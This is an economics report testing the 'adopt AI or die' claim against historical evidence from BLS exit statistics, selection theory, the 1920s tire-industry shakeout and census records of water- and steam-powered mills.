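# Did firms that failed to adopt electricity, computers and the internet die out?

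## The claim that firms must adopt or die, and how to test it

Mark Cuban, an American entrepreneur and investor, told a business conference in Irving, Texas, on March 31, 2026 that in three years there would be two types of companies: "those who are great at AI and those who ..." (Dallas Innovates, 2026). He had made much the same prediction the year before, without a deadline. According to CNBC's *Mark Cuban* (2025), he said companies that hold back from AI will fall behind, just as those that failed to adapt to computers and the internet did. In September 2026, Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, compared a country rejecting AI to one refusing electricity a century ago, according to Slashdot's *OpenAI's Altman Says the Use of AI is 'Non-Negotiable'* (2026).

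Historians and economists can check these comparisons because electricity, computers and the internet have already spread through whole economies, and for each technology some record survives of which businesses adopted it and what happened to the rest. The answer matters to executives and to people concerned about AI safety. Some writers on AI risk argue that competition will push firms to deploy AI before it is safe, and that argument depends on how much a firm loses by waiting.

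### What counts as adoption, and what counts as exit

A general-purpose technology is one that most industries use, that keeps improving, and that prompts further inventions. Steam power, electricity and computing are the standard examples.

Adoption is harder to define, because a business can use a technology a little or rebuild itself around it. One of Cuban's examples is Rebel Cheese, a vegan cheese company in which Cuban has a stake. It wrote a small software agent that photographs each parcel, checks the carrier's invoice against the price list and requests a credit when the two differ. Cuban put the saving at $50,000 a month. The company still makes and ships cheese the same way. But Cuban also said that large companies get little return from AI because they add it to a business that runs the old way, and that to benefit they must "reformulate" the business completely, as firms did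 around the personal computer. By that stricter standard, a firm could give every employee a chatbot and still fail to adapt.

Any figure for adoption needs a label showing whether it covers any use or only deep use, because the two can differ widely for the same technology in the same year. A standard as loose as "great at AI" is also open to hindsight, since any company still trading in 2029 can say it met it. A fair test sets the measure of adoption before counting closures.

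A non-adopter here is a business that still lacks the technology at the date under study, even if it adopts later. Fixing the date matters because a firm has to stay open long enough to adopt anything. Suppose a researcher looks back over twenty years and sorts firms by whether they ever adopted. Every firm that failed in its second year, before the technology was on sale in its town, would be counted as a non-adopter. Non-adopters would then seem more likely to fail, even if the technology had no effect on survival.

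An establishment, or plant, is a single place of business, and a firm may own several. A supermarket chain that shuts one branch loses an establishment but survives as a firm. A business exits when it disappears from the records through closure, sale or merger. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Business Employment Dynamics* (2026), the quarterly count of US businesses with employees, uses narrower terms. A "closing" is any establishment that had staff in one quarter and none in the next, and a "death" is one that then has no staff for four quarters in a row. According to the SBA Office of Advocacy's *Establishment and Startups and Exits* (2019), a guide from the US government's small-business agency, there are about twice as many closings as permanent exits, because closings include temporary shutdowns, such as those of ski lodges in summer.

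### Three versions of the claim

People make at least three different claims in nearly the same words. The strongest is Cuban's claim that non-adopters close within a few years, which this report calls rapid closure. A milder claim is that non-adopters close somewhat more often than otherwise similar adopters. The difference between the two exit rates is the excess exit, which could be as small as a fraction of a percentage point a year or very large. The mildest claim is obsolescence, meaning that the old technique eventually disappears.

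People arguing about AI often move from the claim that a technology became obsolete to the claim that the firms that kept it failed. Hardly any factory runs on a waterwheel today, which is good evidence that waterwheels became obsolete, but it is no evidence that the mills that kept them in 1850 or 1880 went under as a result. Those mills may have bought steam engines later, or closed decades afterwards when their owners died.

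### How a new technology takes over an industry

A technique that every plant in an industry uses can disappear in three ways. Incumbents, the businesses already operating when the period begins, can switch to a new technique. Entrants, the businesses that open during the period, can start with the new technique and replace plants that close for ordinary reasons. Or non-adopters can close because they did not adopt. Only the third is death by non-adoption, but all three end with no plant using the old technique.

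Entry alone can make an old technique rare. Suppose 100 plants all use the old technique and never switch. Each year 8% of them close for reasons unrelated to technology, and an entrant using the new technique replaces each one. After ten years 57 of the 100 places use the new technique, and after twenty years 81 do, even though excess exit was zero throughout.

American businesses turn over quickly. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *18 percent of businesses opening in March 1994 remained open* (2018) tracked 569,419 establishments and found that only 18% lasted the 23 years to March 2017. According to Grimoldby's *The Age of Oregon’s Private Business Establishments* (2026), 57% of private establishments nationwide were less than ten years old in March 2025. But the older ones are much bigger. Establishments that opened before March 1993 made up 14% of the total and employed 38% of the workers.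 Turnover therefore replaces businesses much faster than it replaces the places where most people work. For a technique to disappear from those large old workplaces within a decade or two, many of them would have to switch.

### How many businesses close anyway

Blaming a closure on a missing technology requires knowing the baseline exit rate, which is the share of businesses that close regardless. The Bureau of Labor Statistics counted about 1.23 million establishment deaths in the four quarters to March 2025, or roughly 13% of all private establishments with employees. Most were tiny. They had about three jobs each, and their closure removed less than 3% of private employment.

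New businesses are more likely to close than established ones. Using the same official data, Axios (2025) reported that 51.6% of the businesses that opened in the year to March 2019 were still open five years later. State figures ranged from 41.1% in Washington to 57.6% in West Virginia. The Bureau of Labor Statistics found that 34.7% of establishments that opened in 2013 lasted ten years. A fifth closed in their first year, compared with about 8% of those that reached their ninth year and closed in the next. Survival also varied by industry. Over ten years it was 43.6% in manufacturing, 29.1% in the information sector and 24.5% in mining, oil and gas.

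These differences can bias simple comparisons between adopters and non-adopters. If the adopters in a sample are mostly mature factories and the non-adopters are mostly young shops, the adopters will outlive the non-adopters by a wide margin even if the technology has no effect on survival. The bias can also run the other way. Startups often begin with the newest equipment and tend to fail early, so a simple comparison could make a useful technology appear to increase the risk of failure.

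The baseline exit rate also changes over time. Quarterly deaths were 2.7% to 2.8% of establishments in 2015 and 3.0% to 3.6% in the year to March 2025, which raises the annual rate from about 11% to about 13%. A researcher who compared exit rates before and after a technology arrived could easily attribute such a change to the technology. Comparing adopters with non-adopters in the same years avoids this problem.

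### What a moderate penalty looks like

Suppose that 8% of adopters and 10% of similar non-adopters exit each year. The non-adopters' exit rate is a quarter higher, which is a real penalty. The table shows the share of each group still open after a given time if these rates stay constant. The last column shows the exit rate needed for rapid closure. For nine in ten non-adopters to be gone in three years, about 54% of those still open would have to exit each year, roughly four times the current national rate.

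| Years elapsed | Adopters (8% exit a year) | Non-adopters (10%) | Non-adopters under rapid closure (54%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 92% | 90% | 46% |
| 3 | 78% | 73% | 10% |
| 5 | 66% | 59% | 2% |
| 10 | 43% | 35% | under 1% |

After ten years, about 43% of the adopters and about 35% of the non-adopters survive. Of every 100 non-adopters, 65 have disappeared, but so have 57 of every 100 adopters, so about 57 of those 65 non-adopters would have disappeared even if they had adopted. Blaming all 65 losses on the failure to adopt would be wrong in nearly nine cases out of ten. The ten-year gap in this example is about the same as the actual gap in survival between new manufacturing plants (43.6%) and new American businesses in general (34.7%). A gap of this size matters, but it is far too small to mean that non-adopters die out.

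A penalty of this size is also hard to detect. At the usual statistical standards (a 5% significance level and an 80% chance of finding a gap that exists), a researcher with one year of data would need about 3,200 adopters and 3,200 non-adopters to tell a closure rate of 8% from one of 10%. With ten years of follow-up, about 500 of each would be enough. Many historical samples are smaller than that. A few dozen plants would be enough to show rapid closure among non-adopters, so a small sample with no difference in closures rules that out, but it doesn't rule out a moderate excess.

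### Two standing problems of measurement

Even a large sample with a clear gap in exit rates doesn't show that adoption helps firms survive, because firms choose whether to adopt. Those with better managers, more cash or more skilled workers tend to adopt first, which economists call self-selection. Suppose a technology has no effect on survival, but well-run firms buy it and badly run firms don't. If well-run firms exit at 8% a year and badly run firms at 10%, as they always have, the data would match the first two columns of the table exactly. A consultant could then present the data as proof that firms die because they fail to adopt.

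Causation can also run the other way, with a firm failing to adopt a technology because its owner expects it to close. An owner who plans to retire in two years, or who can see that the business is failing, has little reason to install a new engine or computer system.

Researchers can partly correct for existing differences between adopters and non-adopters in two ways. They can compare businesses of the same age, size and industry that were equally productive before the technology arrived. Better still, they can find something outside the owner's control that made adoption easier in some places than in others, such as local geography or the date a network reached a town, and check whether businesses in the harder places closed more often. If a study does neither, the raw difference in closure rates between adopters and non-adopters probably overstates the technology's effect.

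The other standing problem is that many exits are really mergers or sales. If a competitor buys a profitable firm and retires its name, the firm disappears from the list, even though its owners may have profited from the sale. Modern statisticians try to keep such cases out of the closure figures. The Bureau of Labor Statistics follows each establishment by an identification number. When the number changes, it looks for a recorded successor, then for a match on name, address and telephone number, and an analyst examines any remaining cases. The Bureau still warns that missed links can lead it to overstate closings. Firms are harder to track than establishments because they are defined by ownership, which changes in a sale. In the separate set of US business records described in the Census Bureau's *About this Program*, a "new" firm can be several years old at its start if it begins by acquiring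 an existing establishment. A historian who has to match plants by the owner's name has less information, and may count a sale to a neighbor as a closure.

What it means for a firm to go out of business depends on its size. In the last quarter of 2025, firms that closed (some only for the season) shed 911,000 jobs. Firms with fewer than 50 employees accounted for 874,000 of those, and firms with 250 or more for 5,000. Large companies seldom close; they shrink, or another company buys them. So "went out of business" has a fairly plain meaning for a corner shop, but for a large company it usually has to be measured by lost sales, a fallen share price or a takeover.

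### Which records exist for which technology

The evidence is uneven across technologies. The best records of individual plants are for steam, because nineteenth-century census takers wrote down what powered each mill, so researchers can compare mills that stayed with water with mills that used steam. Evidence on electrification comes from factory records, and evidence on computers comes from surveys that asked manufacturing plants which equipment they used. For the internet, the most useful comparisons are between local markets. Share prices and company rankings show how large firms fared through several of these changes, and general statistics on productivity and closure measure how fast markets remove weak businesses of every kind. Surveys and company data on AI cover only a few years, and Cuban's three years do not end until the spring of 2029.

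## What economic theory predicts for firms that do not adopt

The claim that firms must adopt or die rests on a theory of competition in which customers and money flow to efficient firms until the inefficient ones close. In *Uncertainty, Evolution, and Economic Theory*, Alchian (1950) compared this process to natural selection. Profitable firms survive and those that lose money disappear, whether or not their owners understood what they were doing. Alchian imagined thousands of travelers leaving Chicago on roads they pick at random, when only one road has gas stations. Soon only the travelers on that road are still moving.

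In Alchian's argument, a firm needs only some profit to survive, not the highest possible, and its profit depends on its actual rivals. A mill with an old engine is in little danger while nearly all its competitors have old engines too. Alchian also expected owners to imitate whatever successful firms had in common, which can spread a technique without any firm closing. He did not estimate in the essay how many years any of this would take.

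Three years later the economist Milton Friedman argued that surviving firms behave as if they had found the best course open to them, a stronger claim than Alchian's that survivors are better than their rivals. Critics had complained that real managers don't calculate the way economic models assume. Friedman replied that this hardly matters, because firms that happen to act as if they maximized profits will prosper and expand, while the others lose resources. *Evolutionary Logics of Strategy and Organization*, the introduction to a journal issue on the subject, describes this as the extreme form of the selection argument. If Friedman was right, a technology that lowers costs should end up in every surviving firm.

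Winter (1964), in *Economic "Natural Selection" and the Theory of the Firm*, critiqued Friedman's argument. Hodgson (1994), in *Optimisation and Evolution*, wrote that this critique was less well known than Friedman's article, which economists still often quoted. Winter (2016), in *Pursuing the Evolutionary Agenda in Economics and Management Research*, recalled building simple mathematical models of an industry and finding that Friedman's conclusion depended on assumptions about several key issues that Friedman had not mentioned.

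Selection can favor a good practice only if firms stick to it. A firm that finds the cheapest method this year and drops it the next gains little lasting advantage. Profitable firms must also want to expand and be able to pay for it. A family mill with low costs and no wish to grow takes few customers from its competitors. The entry of new firms also matters. *A Baseline Model of Industry Evolution* (Winter, Kaniovski and Dosi, 1997) models industries in which firms differ and new ones keep arriving at random. If some of the arrivals are inefficient, the industry will always contain weak firms that competition has not yet removed.

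Richard Nelson and Winter developed a general alternative in their 1982 book *An Evolutionary Theory of Economic Change*. Their firms follow decision rules and search for better ones instead of calculating the best option. The most profitable firms still tend to drive others out of business, but the theory does not focus on where the industry finally settles. In *Evolutionary Theorizing in Economics* (2002), Nelson and Winter described firms' behavior as a matter of skills and routines shaped by learning and selection. For a non-adopter, how the industry changes along the way matters more than where it settles, because a firm with no long-run future may still trade for decades.

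Selection can also favor weaker firms. *Evolutionary Logics of Strategy and Organization* reviews models by Carroll and Harrison in which competition between organizations took a very long time to settle, and weaker strategies often survived if they had become established early. It also describes a model by Denrell, Liu and Le Mens in which luck carries over from one period to the next and is occasionally extreme, so that over time the best results come to depend more on luck than on skill.

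### How fast market shares shift

Economists who model selection often borrow the replicator equation from biology. In its market version, a firm's share of sales grows in proportion to its cost advantage over the average:

ds/dt = λ × s × (C − c)

Here s is the firm's market share, c is its unit cost, and C is the industry's average unit cost, weighted by market share. The number λ (lambda) measures how readily sales move to lower-cost producers. A firm with average costs keeps its share, and a firm with higher costs loses share.

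Firms that keep an old technique lose market share slowly while most of their rivals also use it, and faster once most have switched. Suppose the old technique costs $1.00 a unit, the new one costs $0.90, and λ is 0.5 a year per dollar of cost difference. When old-technique firms hold 90% of the market, the average cost is $0.99 and their share shrinks at 0.5% a year. When they hold 10%, the average cost is $0.91 and their share shrinks at 4.5% a year.

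The odds of the old technique, meaning its share divided by the new technique's share, fall at a constant rate, λ times the cost gap, which is 5% a year in this example. The table shows what different rates imply for a technique that starts with 90% of the market.

| Fall in the odds per year | Years for the odds to halve | Years for the share to fall from 90% to 50% | Years for the share to fall from 90% to 10% |
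|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 35 | 110 | 220 |
| 5% | 14 | 44 | 88 |
| 10% | 7 | 22 | 44 |

To fall from 90% to 10% in three years, the old technique would have to lose about 77% of its odds each year. The equation allows this, because λ has to be measured, but the decline would be about thirty times as fast as in the 5% case.

Firms can also lose market share without closing. If the market grows by 3% a year, the combined sales of the old-technique firms in this example grow by about 2.5% a year at first. Those sales begin to shrink only when the new technique has 60% of the market, after about 52 years.

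### Why customers matter

How quickly a laggard loses sales depends partly on how much its customers care about price. The elasticity of demand is the percentage fall in a firm's sales volume when its price rises by one percent. It is higher when customers have more close substitutes for the firm's product.

If two firms set prices by adding the same percentage to unit cost, and one has costs 10% below the other's, its price is also 10% lower. If the price elasticity of demand is constant, the higher-cost firm's revenue as a fraction of its rival's is 0.9 raised to the power (elasticity − 1). That is about 81% at an elasticity of 3, 59% at 6 and 35% at 11.

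Whether the laggard can survive on that revenue depends on its overheads. In the middle case, suppose both firms set prices 20% above unit cost, which leaves a sixth of revenue after production costs. If the rival sells $10 million a year, the laggard sells about $5.9 million and has about $980,000 left to cover overheads (rent, managers and interest). With overheads of $800,000, it makes a modest profit. With overheads of $1.2 million, it loses about $220,000 a year, while a rival with the same overheads makes about $470,000.

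### Why old plants keep running

A firm that has already paid for its equipment can keep operating at a lower output price than a firm that still has to buy its equipment. Under a rule given by the Australian economist W. E. G. Salter, a firm should keep an old plant running as long as the price of its output covers running costs such as wages, fuel and materials, because the money spent building the plant is gone whether it runs or not. A waterwheel on an existing dam is an example of equipment that costs a lot to build and little to run.

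Suppose an old plant costs $80 a ton to run. A new plant costs $60 a ton to run, plus $30 a ton to recover the cost of building it. Entrants will build new plants until the price falls to $90 a ton. At that price the old plant still earns $10 a ton above its running costs, and its owner has no reason to replace it, because production in a new plant would cost $90 a ton including construction. Both plants therefore keep operating, even though the new one's running costs are 25% lower.

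The old plant is no longer worth running once better or cheaper machines push the price below $80. That takes nearly twelve years if the price falls by 1% a year, and a little over two if it falls by 5%. A large repair bill or a good offer for the land would bring its closure forward.

Salter's rule also explains why entrants often adopt before incumbents. If an incumbent switches while the price is $90, its switching cost includes the $10 a ton that its old plant still earns, a loss that an entrant doesn't face. But the rule only covers when to scrap a plant. It doesn't predict when the firm that owns the plant will close, because an owner with cash or credit can wait until the old plant stops making money and then build a new one.

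Besides already having old equipment, a firm may delay because finding out about better technologies is costly. In the model in *Competitive Diffusion* (1993), this cost leads firms to use different technologies. When the old equipment wears out, a firm that waited because of its equipment will buy the new kind, while a firm that doesn't understand the new technique may buy the old kind again.

### The tire industry, where non-adopters did exit

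In some industries, theory predicts that non-adopters will leave in large numbers. Jovanovic and MacDonald (1994), in *The Life Cycle of a Competitive Industry*, modeled such an industry and estimated the model with data from American tire makers. In the model, one invention starts the industry. A second invention later raises the best size for a firm, and new firms rush in to try it. Mastering it is difficult and depends partly on luck.

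Firms that master the invention expand. Since the demand curve stays fixed, their extra output pushes the price down until firms without the invention earn no more than they could in some other business. After that, each additional firm that masters it forces out a firm that hasn't, until only firms with the invention remain. Economists call a sharp fall in the number of producers a shakeout.

The tire industry had a severe shakeout. According to Buenstorf and Klepper's *Submarket Dynamics and Innovation*, the number of producers fell from 278 in 1922 to 122 in 1929 and 49 in 1950, even though output grew strongly until 1929. An average of 7.6% of tire makers left the industry each year from 1905 to 1922, compared with 19.7% from 1922 to 1930.

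Researchers disagree about which technology caused the tire makers' exits. The working-paper version of Jovanovic and MacDonald's study, *The Life-Cycle of a Competitive Industry* (1994), attributes them to the Banbury mixer, a 1916 machine that mixes rubber with chemicals. Buenstorf and Klepper doubt this. They searched 12,610 American tire-related patents issued between 1901 and 1930 and found only 17 that referred to Banbury, 15 of them for inventions by Fernley Banbury, the mixer's inventor. The foundry that made the mixer sold it to tire makers and helped them fit it into their production, so the tire makers had little to work out for themselves.

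The patent evidence is indirect because patents don't record who bought a mixer. The mixer could also have hurt small firms by making large plants cheaper to run. That explanation is less convincing because, as Buenstorf and Klepper note, the leading tire makers were already far bigger than efficient production required.

They point instead to the cord tire, which had layers of strong parallel threads where older tires had woven fabric. It ran cooler and lasted longer, but it needed its own machinery, and in 1917 it made up only 10% of sales. In 1920 Firestone found a better way to make rubber stick to the cords. That led to the wide, low-pressure balloon tire, and by 1925 nearly all tires sold were cord tires.

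A trade journal from October 1920 shows which firms had adopted cord tires by then. Of the 162 tire makers that Buenstorf and Klepper could match to their records, 122 made cord tires and 40 did not. The cord makers' annual exit rate after 1920 was 52% lower. After adjusting for firm age and size, the estimated gap is between 42% and 63%, depending on the size class, though these figures are imprecise because there were only 40 non-adopters. This gap is much larger than the one between the 8% and 10% exit rates used earlier to illustrate a moderate disadvantage from not adopting.

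Adopting still did not guarantee survival. Buenstorf and Klepper recorded 128 exits among the 162 firms. Even if all 40 non-adopters exited, at least 88 of the 122 adopters (72%) did too. The largest cord makers also had an exit rate 43% below that of the smallest.

Some of the gap between adopters and non-adopters probably comes from self-selection. In Buenstorf and Klepper's model, a fabric-tire maker starts making cord tires only if the expected profits exceed the cost of learning the new business, and those profits depend on the firm's size and how long it expects to survive. Among firms that entered before 1915, about 90% of the larger ones made cord tires by 1920, compared with 70% of the smaller ones, although the sample is too small for the difference to be statistically significant.

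In the tire shakeout, an average of 19.7% of firms exited each year. At that rate, about half of firms are gone after three years and about one in nine is left after ten. The average covers both adopters and non-adopters. If non-adopters made up a quarter of the industry, as in 1920, and left at twice the adopters' rate, their exit rate would have been a little over 30% a year. That is very high, but well below the 54% a year that rapid closure requires.

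After 1925 only about two firms a year entered the tire industry, and by 1931 the four largest producers, all early entrants, had 79% of the market. Buenstorf and Klepper argue that this happened because large firms profit more from research. Saving ten cents a tire is worth $100,000 a year to a firm that makes a million tires and $1,000 to one that makes ten thousand. Large firms therefore spend more on research, which lowers their costs further and helps them grow even larger.

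Jovanovic and Tse (2006), in *Creative Destruction in Industries*, write that most industries go through a shakeout, generally while output keeps rising. Klepper and Simons (1997), in *Technological Extinctions of Industrial Firms*, studied four sharp shakeouts, in tires, automobiles, televisions and penicillin. But a shakeout doesn't by itself show that firms died because they failed to adopt something. Carree and Thurik (2000), in *The Life Cycle of the U.S. Tire Industry*, explain one without a single decisive invention. In their model, unit costs decline gradually and competition increases, leaving less and less room for small firms at the edge of the market.

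Another possibility is that too many firms entered and the weaker ones then discovered that they were weak. Entry surged just before the tire shakeout, with 249 new firms between 1917 and 1922. Buenstorf and Klepper tested this explanation by looking only at firms that entered after 1917. Even among these latecomers, the cord makers had a 40% lower exit rate through 1935, so the surge in entry can't fully explain the shakeout.

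### What protects laggards and what exposes them

A non-adopter's chances depend heavily on its industry and its owners. Four things can protect it:

- Its customers may be local. A brickworks with costs $10 a ton above a distant rival's is safe if the rival has to pay $15 a ton for freight.
- Its product may be different enough that customers will pay more for it. This is the low-elasticity case, in which a 10% cost disadvantage still left a firm with 81% of its rival's revenue.
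- Its equipment may be paid off, so that it can keep running at prices too low to justify a new plant.
- Its owners may accept low returns. Friedman allowed that a losing business can last if someone adds resources from outside. An owner who could earn $70,000 elsewhere but takes $50,000 from the shop is in effect adding $20,000 a year. The accounts may even show a profit.

Large organizations sometimes have another kind of protection. *Evolutionary Logics of Strategy and Organization* describes William Barnett's theory that institutional advantages shield them from failure, so they can survive even when they are weak competitors, whereas a small firm has to be a strong one to last.

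A firm that lags in adopting a new technology is more vulnerable when its rivals sell the same product. If buyers see no difference between one supplier's steel or flour and another's, a firm with high costs has to match the lowest price or lose most of its sales. Falling prices also make the firm more vulnerable, because they use up the margin that keeps an old plant running.

Large economies of scale also endanger firms by reducing the number that the market has room for. Suppose the most efficient size for a firm rises from 1% of the market to 10%. A market that held a hundred firms now has room for ten, and the other ninety must leave or merge even if all of them are willing to adopt. Some of those ninety will seem to have failed because they didn't adopt, when in fact they were too small.

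### When theory predicts rapid death

Several conditions must hold at once for non-adopters to disappear within a few years. The new technique must either quickly push the price below non-adopters' running costs or replace their product, as the cord tire replaced the fabric tire. Customers must be willing to switch suppliers, and the non-adopters' owners must be unwilling or unable to cover losses.

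The laggards must also be unable to catch up in time. This is most likely when the technique requires skills they lack, when it is profitable only at a size they can't reach, or when nobody will lend them the money to switch. They are much more likely to catch up when a supplier will sell the technique to anyone and help install it, as the makers of the Banbury mixer did.

Finally, other firms must be able to serve the customers that non-adopters lose. Suppose adopters have 20% of a market of constant size. To take over 90% of the non-adopters' sales within three years, they would have to raise their output by about 66% a year, or less if new firms took some of those sales. Adopters can rarely grow that fast in industries where it takes years to build factories and train workers, and the delay gives non-adopters time to adopt.

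## Census records of mills that kept water power when steam arrived

This report covers steam first because the US census returns that recorded each mill's power source still exist for 1850 to 1880, in tens of thousands of handwritten pages. No such returns survive from the decades around 1900, when American factories electrified.

*Gaining Steam* (Hornbeck, Hsu and colleagues, 2025) uses these returns to study flour and lumber mills. Flour milling was the largest American industry by revenue at the time, and lumber milling had the most plants. Water and steam mills bought the same grain or logs, sold the same products, and worked in much the same way apart from their source of power. Most sold to nearby customers, because flour spoiled and lumber was expensive to haul. Each county was therefore a small market, typically with about ten mills in each industry. The sample contains about 80,000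 mill records from 689 counties.

The census didn't give mills ID numbers, so a team matched them by hand from one census to the next. Two people separately searched for each mill by its owner's name, product and location, and a third settled any disagreement. For example, Alson Rogers owned a lumber mill in Warren, Pennsylvania, and when he died in 1867, his sons took it over and built a steam engine. The mill counts as a survivor, but it would have counted as an exit if Rogers had sold it to a stranger.

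### Water mills outlasted steam mills

The table shows the share of each kind of mill that the team found again ten years later. The yearly exit rates are the constant rates that would produce those shares.

| Decade | Water mills surviving | Steam mills surviving | Yearly exit, water | Yearly exit, steam |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1850 to 1860 | 20.9% | 14.0% | 14.5% | 17.8% |
| 1860 to 1870 | 21.3% | 13.4% | 14.3% | 18.2% |
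| 1870 to 1880 | 25.6% | 19.5% | 12.7% | 15.1% |

Mills that kept water power disappeared at a lower rate than steam mills in every decade. In the 1850s, about 14.5% of water mills disappeared each year, compared with about 18% of steam mills. The 1850 sample of about 18,000 mills, roughly a tenth of them steam-powered, is large enough to rule out chance as the explanation.

These raw rates don't account for other differences between steam and water mills. Steam mills were younger, for example, and young businesses tend to fail more often. In 1870, 90% of steam mills had opened within the previous ten years, compared with 84% of water mills. That difference is too small to explain much. Age could account for the whole gap of the 1870s only if the survival rate of older mills were about 100 percentage points higher than that of new ones.

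Location probably explains more of the difference in survival. Steam mills were more common in counties with little water power, where mills of all kinds tended to close sooner. Hornbeck and colleagues estimate that in the 1850s water mills survived about 19% less often in counties with one standard deviation less water power. (A county one standard deviation below average has less water power than about five counties in six.) If the typical steam mill's county had that much less water power than the typical water mill's, adjusting for location would lower the water mills' ten-year survival rate from 20.9% to about 17%, closing a little over half of the gap with steam mills.

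The result is more surprising because steam mills were larger on average, and larger mills usually lasted longer. Among all mills open in 1850, 23.1% of those in the top quarter by revenue survived the decade, compared with 16.8% of those in the bottom quarter.

Sales to new owners also count as exits, so if steam mills changed hands more often than water mills, their exit rate would look too high. Local histories suggest that most of the mills that disappeared from the census had stopped working, though some had new owners. The census missed any mill that opened and closed between two counts.

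Because of these problems, the table can't prove that a waterwheel helped a mill survive. But it does rule out rapid closure, which would have required about 54% of non-adopters to exit each year.

Overhead gave steam mills a plausible reason to fail more often. Even a small one employed a full-time engineer and a fireman and burned fuel all day to keep the engine hot, however little grain came in. In Canal Dover, Ohio, the Hardesty brothers inherited a profitable grist mill in 1869 and within a decade borrowed to buy a steam engine. The business dissolved a few years later, and a later history suggests the debt as one possible cause. Engines could also explode, as one did at the Graue Mill in Oak Brook, Illinois.

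### Mills closed more often where steam was more common

Hornbeck and colleagues also compared counties by how much power their rivers could supply, which mill owners couldn't control. The power available from a stretch of river is proportional to its flow multiplied by the height it falls. Where rivers offered little power, water mills needed costlier dams and ponds, so new mills were more likely to use steam. The researchers calculated each county's water power potential from modern river data and adjusted for the amount of water, the ruggedness of the land, and access to markets and coal.

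In counties with one standard deviation less water power, the share of new mills using steam was 17 to 19 percentage points higher, and the number of mills grew about 22% more in the 1850s. But existing mills in these counties were about 24% less likely to survive ten years in the 1850s, 28% less likely in the 1860s and 16% less likely in the 1870s, probably because new steam mills took their customers.

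This result is consistent with the survival table because extra competition can hurt every existing mill, whatever its source of power. In the 1850s and 1860s, low water power reduced the survival of both steam and water mills, and the estimates are too imprecise to determine which suffered more. For water mills in the 1850s, it raised the exit rate from 14.5% to about 16% a year. That increase is close to the moderate penalty discussed earlier (10% a year instead of 8%), but it comes from facing more competitors, which steam mills also faced.

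The results for the 1870s are different. In counties with less water power, water mills' survival was still about 19% lower, but steam mills' survival was no lower, and the difference between the two is statistically significant. This is only one result from one decade, but it is what one would expect if keeping water power became riskier as steam improved and spread.

### Why new mills kept choosing water

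The change from water to steam came mostly through new mills. In 1860, 29% of the mills that had opened since the previous census used steam, compared with 8% of surviving mills that had used water ten years earlier. By 1880, these shares had risen to about 47% and 12%. Of the steam mills operating in 1880, 84% had opened within the decade and only 5% had switched from water during it.

Only 2% of the mills in the 1880 census had existed in 1850, so water power would have almost disappeared in those thirty years if every new mill had used steam. But more than half of the new mills of the 1870s still installed waterwheels.

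To explain this, Hornbeck and colleagues built a model in which mill owners decide whether to open, which power source to use, and when to switch or close. They chose parameters that made its results match the census records. They estimate that steam lowered the cost of producing an additional unit by about 9% but raised the fixed cost of running a mill from $269 to $757 a year. The median mill had sales of about $2,500 in 1850.

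These numbers imply how large a mill had to be for steam to be profitable. The model sets the elasticity of demand for a single mill's output at 6, which leaves a mill with a sixth of its revenue after it pays for labor and materials. If a mill with 9% lower costs cuts its price to match, its revenue rises by about 56%. The table gives the resulting yearly profit for mills of three sizes, before the cost of buying the wheel or engine.

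| Yearly sales using water | Profit using water | Yearly sales using steam | Profit using steam |
|---|---|---|---|
| $2,500 (the median) | $148 | $3,900 | –$107 |
| $5,250 | $606 | $8,190 | $608 |
| $7,500 | $981 | $11,700 | $1,194 |

The break-even size is a little over twice the median. The median mill makes a small profit with water and a loss with steam, because the extra sales from steam don't cover the extra overhead. So for more than half of all mills, a waterwheel was more profitable from year to year. Most of the non-adopters in the survival table were probably small firms using the power source that suited them, rather than firms resisting progress.

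This calculation leaves out changes over time in the price of steam and in how many neighboring mills used it. In the model, the price of installing steam falls from about $1,030 at first to $583 in 1850 and eventually to $219, compared with $433 for water power. This drop made steam more attractive to small mills in later decades. Steam also worked better where more neighbors used it, perhaps because more local people knew how to install and repair engines. In a county where every mill used steam, this benefit would have lowered the break-even size to about one and a half times the median.

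A mill that opened with water power could later outgrow it. By then the owner had paid for a wheel, a dam and a pond, which were hard to sell separately from the mill. Hornbeck and colleagues estimate that switching to steam cost the median mill about two months' revenue, 93% of which was the value of the abandoned water equipment. As under Salter's rule, it could make sense for an owner to keep running equipment that was no longer worth building.

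The researchers call this process recurring lock-in. Small firms open with the old technology because it is cheaper to start with, and those that grow then face a switching cost that a new firm wouldn't. The researchers estimate that in 1850, a third of the mills that would have chosen steam if they were starting afresh were still using water. New firms therefore displace an old technology more slowly than they might, because some of them adopt it too.

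### What happened to owners who switched

Two months' revenue is a substantial cost but not a prohibitive one, and some owners paid it. Local histories suggest that they usually switched because they had outgrown their stream or lost their right to its water. In Columbus, Wisconsin, J. S. Manning's customers often waited weeks to have their grain ground. His mill used only water in the 1870 census and only steam in the 1880 census. Others switched after a fire destroyed the old mill or when a son took over. When Chauncey Knight converted a family flour mill in Monroe, New York, to steam, people predicted that it would fail because water power was so much cheaper, but it sold meal for much less than its competitors did.

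Over a decade, mills that switched to steam roughly doubled their revenue relative to similar mills that kept using water. Much of that difference may have arisen because growing mills had the most reason to buy an engine. Steam was also not always an improvement. Charles Gwinn, a prominent miller in Baltimore, built a steam mill in 1813 but soon stopped using steam because it cost too much to run.

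The arrival of steam slightly lowered the value, as a group, of mills that were already open in 1830, just before steam became widely available, according to a simulation by Hornbeck and colleagues. In an average county, sales by later entrants rose by 144%, while sales by the 1830 mills rose by 0.2%, and more competition lowered the older mills' profits. Their net loss in value was small because owners could close a failing mill or switch to steam.

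The real losses may have been larger, because the model seems to understate how much new competitors hurt existing mills, at least in the 1850s. It predicts that having less water power would reduce mills' survival by about 5% in that decade, but the actual reduction was about 24%.

In the simulations, making it free to switch to steam wouldn't have helped incumbent mills much. They would have saved the cost of abandoning their water wheels, but faced more new competitors and more rivals switching to steam. Customers got most of the benefit, through lower prices and greater output. Similarly, an executive who adopts a new technology because everyone else is doing so may leave the firm better off than if it hadn't adopted, but worse off than before the technology arrived.

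### How fixed costs affect the speed of adoption

Steam took decades to spread, but the same model can produce much faster change. Hornbeck and colleagues simulated two imaginary technologies that would each end up in half of all firms in the long run. One, like steam, was expensive to install, but each additional unit cost little. The other was cheap to install but cost more per unit. They started with an industry that used one technology, introduced the other, and measured how long the new one took to reach 47% of firms.

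The technology with high fixed costs took 16 years to spread, while the one with low fixed costs took less than one year, even though incumbents faced switching costs in both cases. Small new firms could afford the cheaper technology immediately, so they avoided getting locked into the old one. Without switching costs, either technology would have reached its final share at once.

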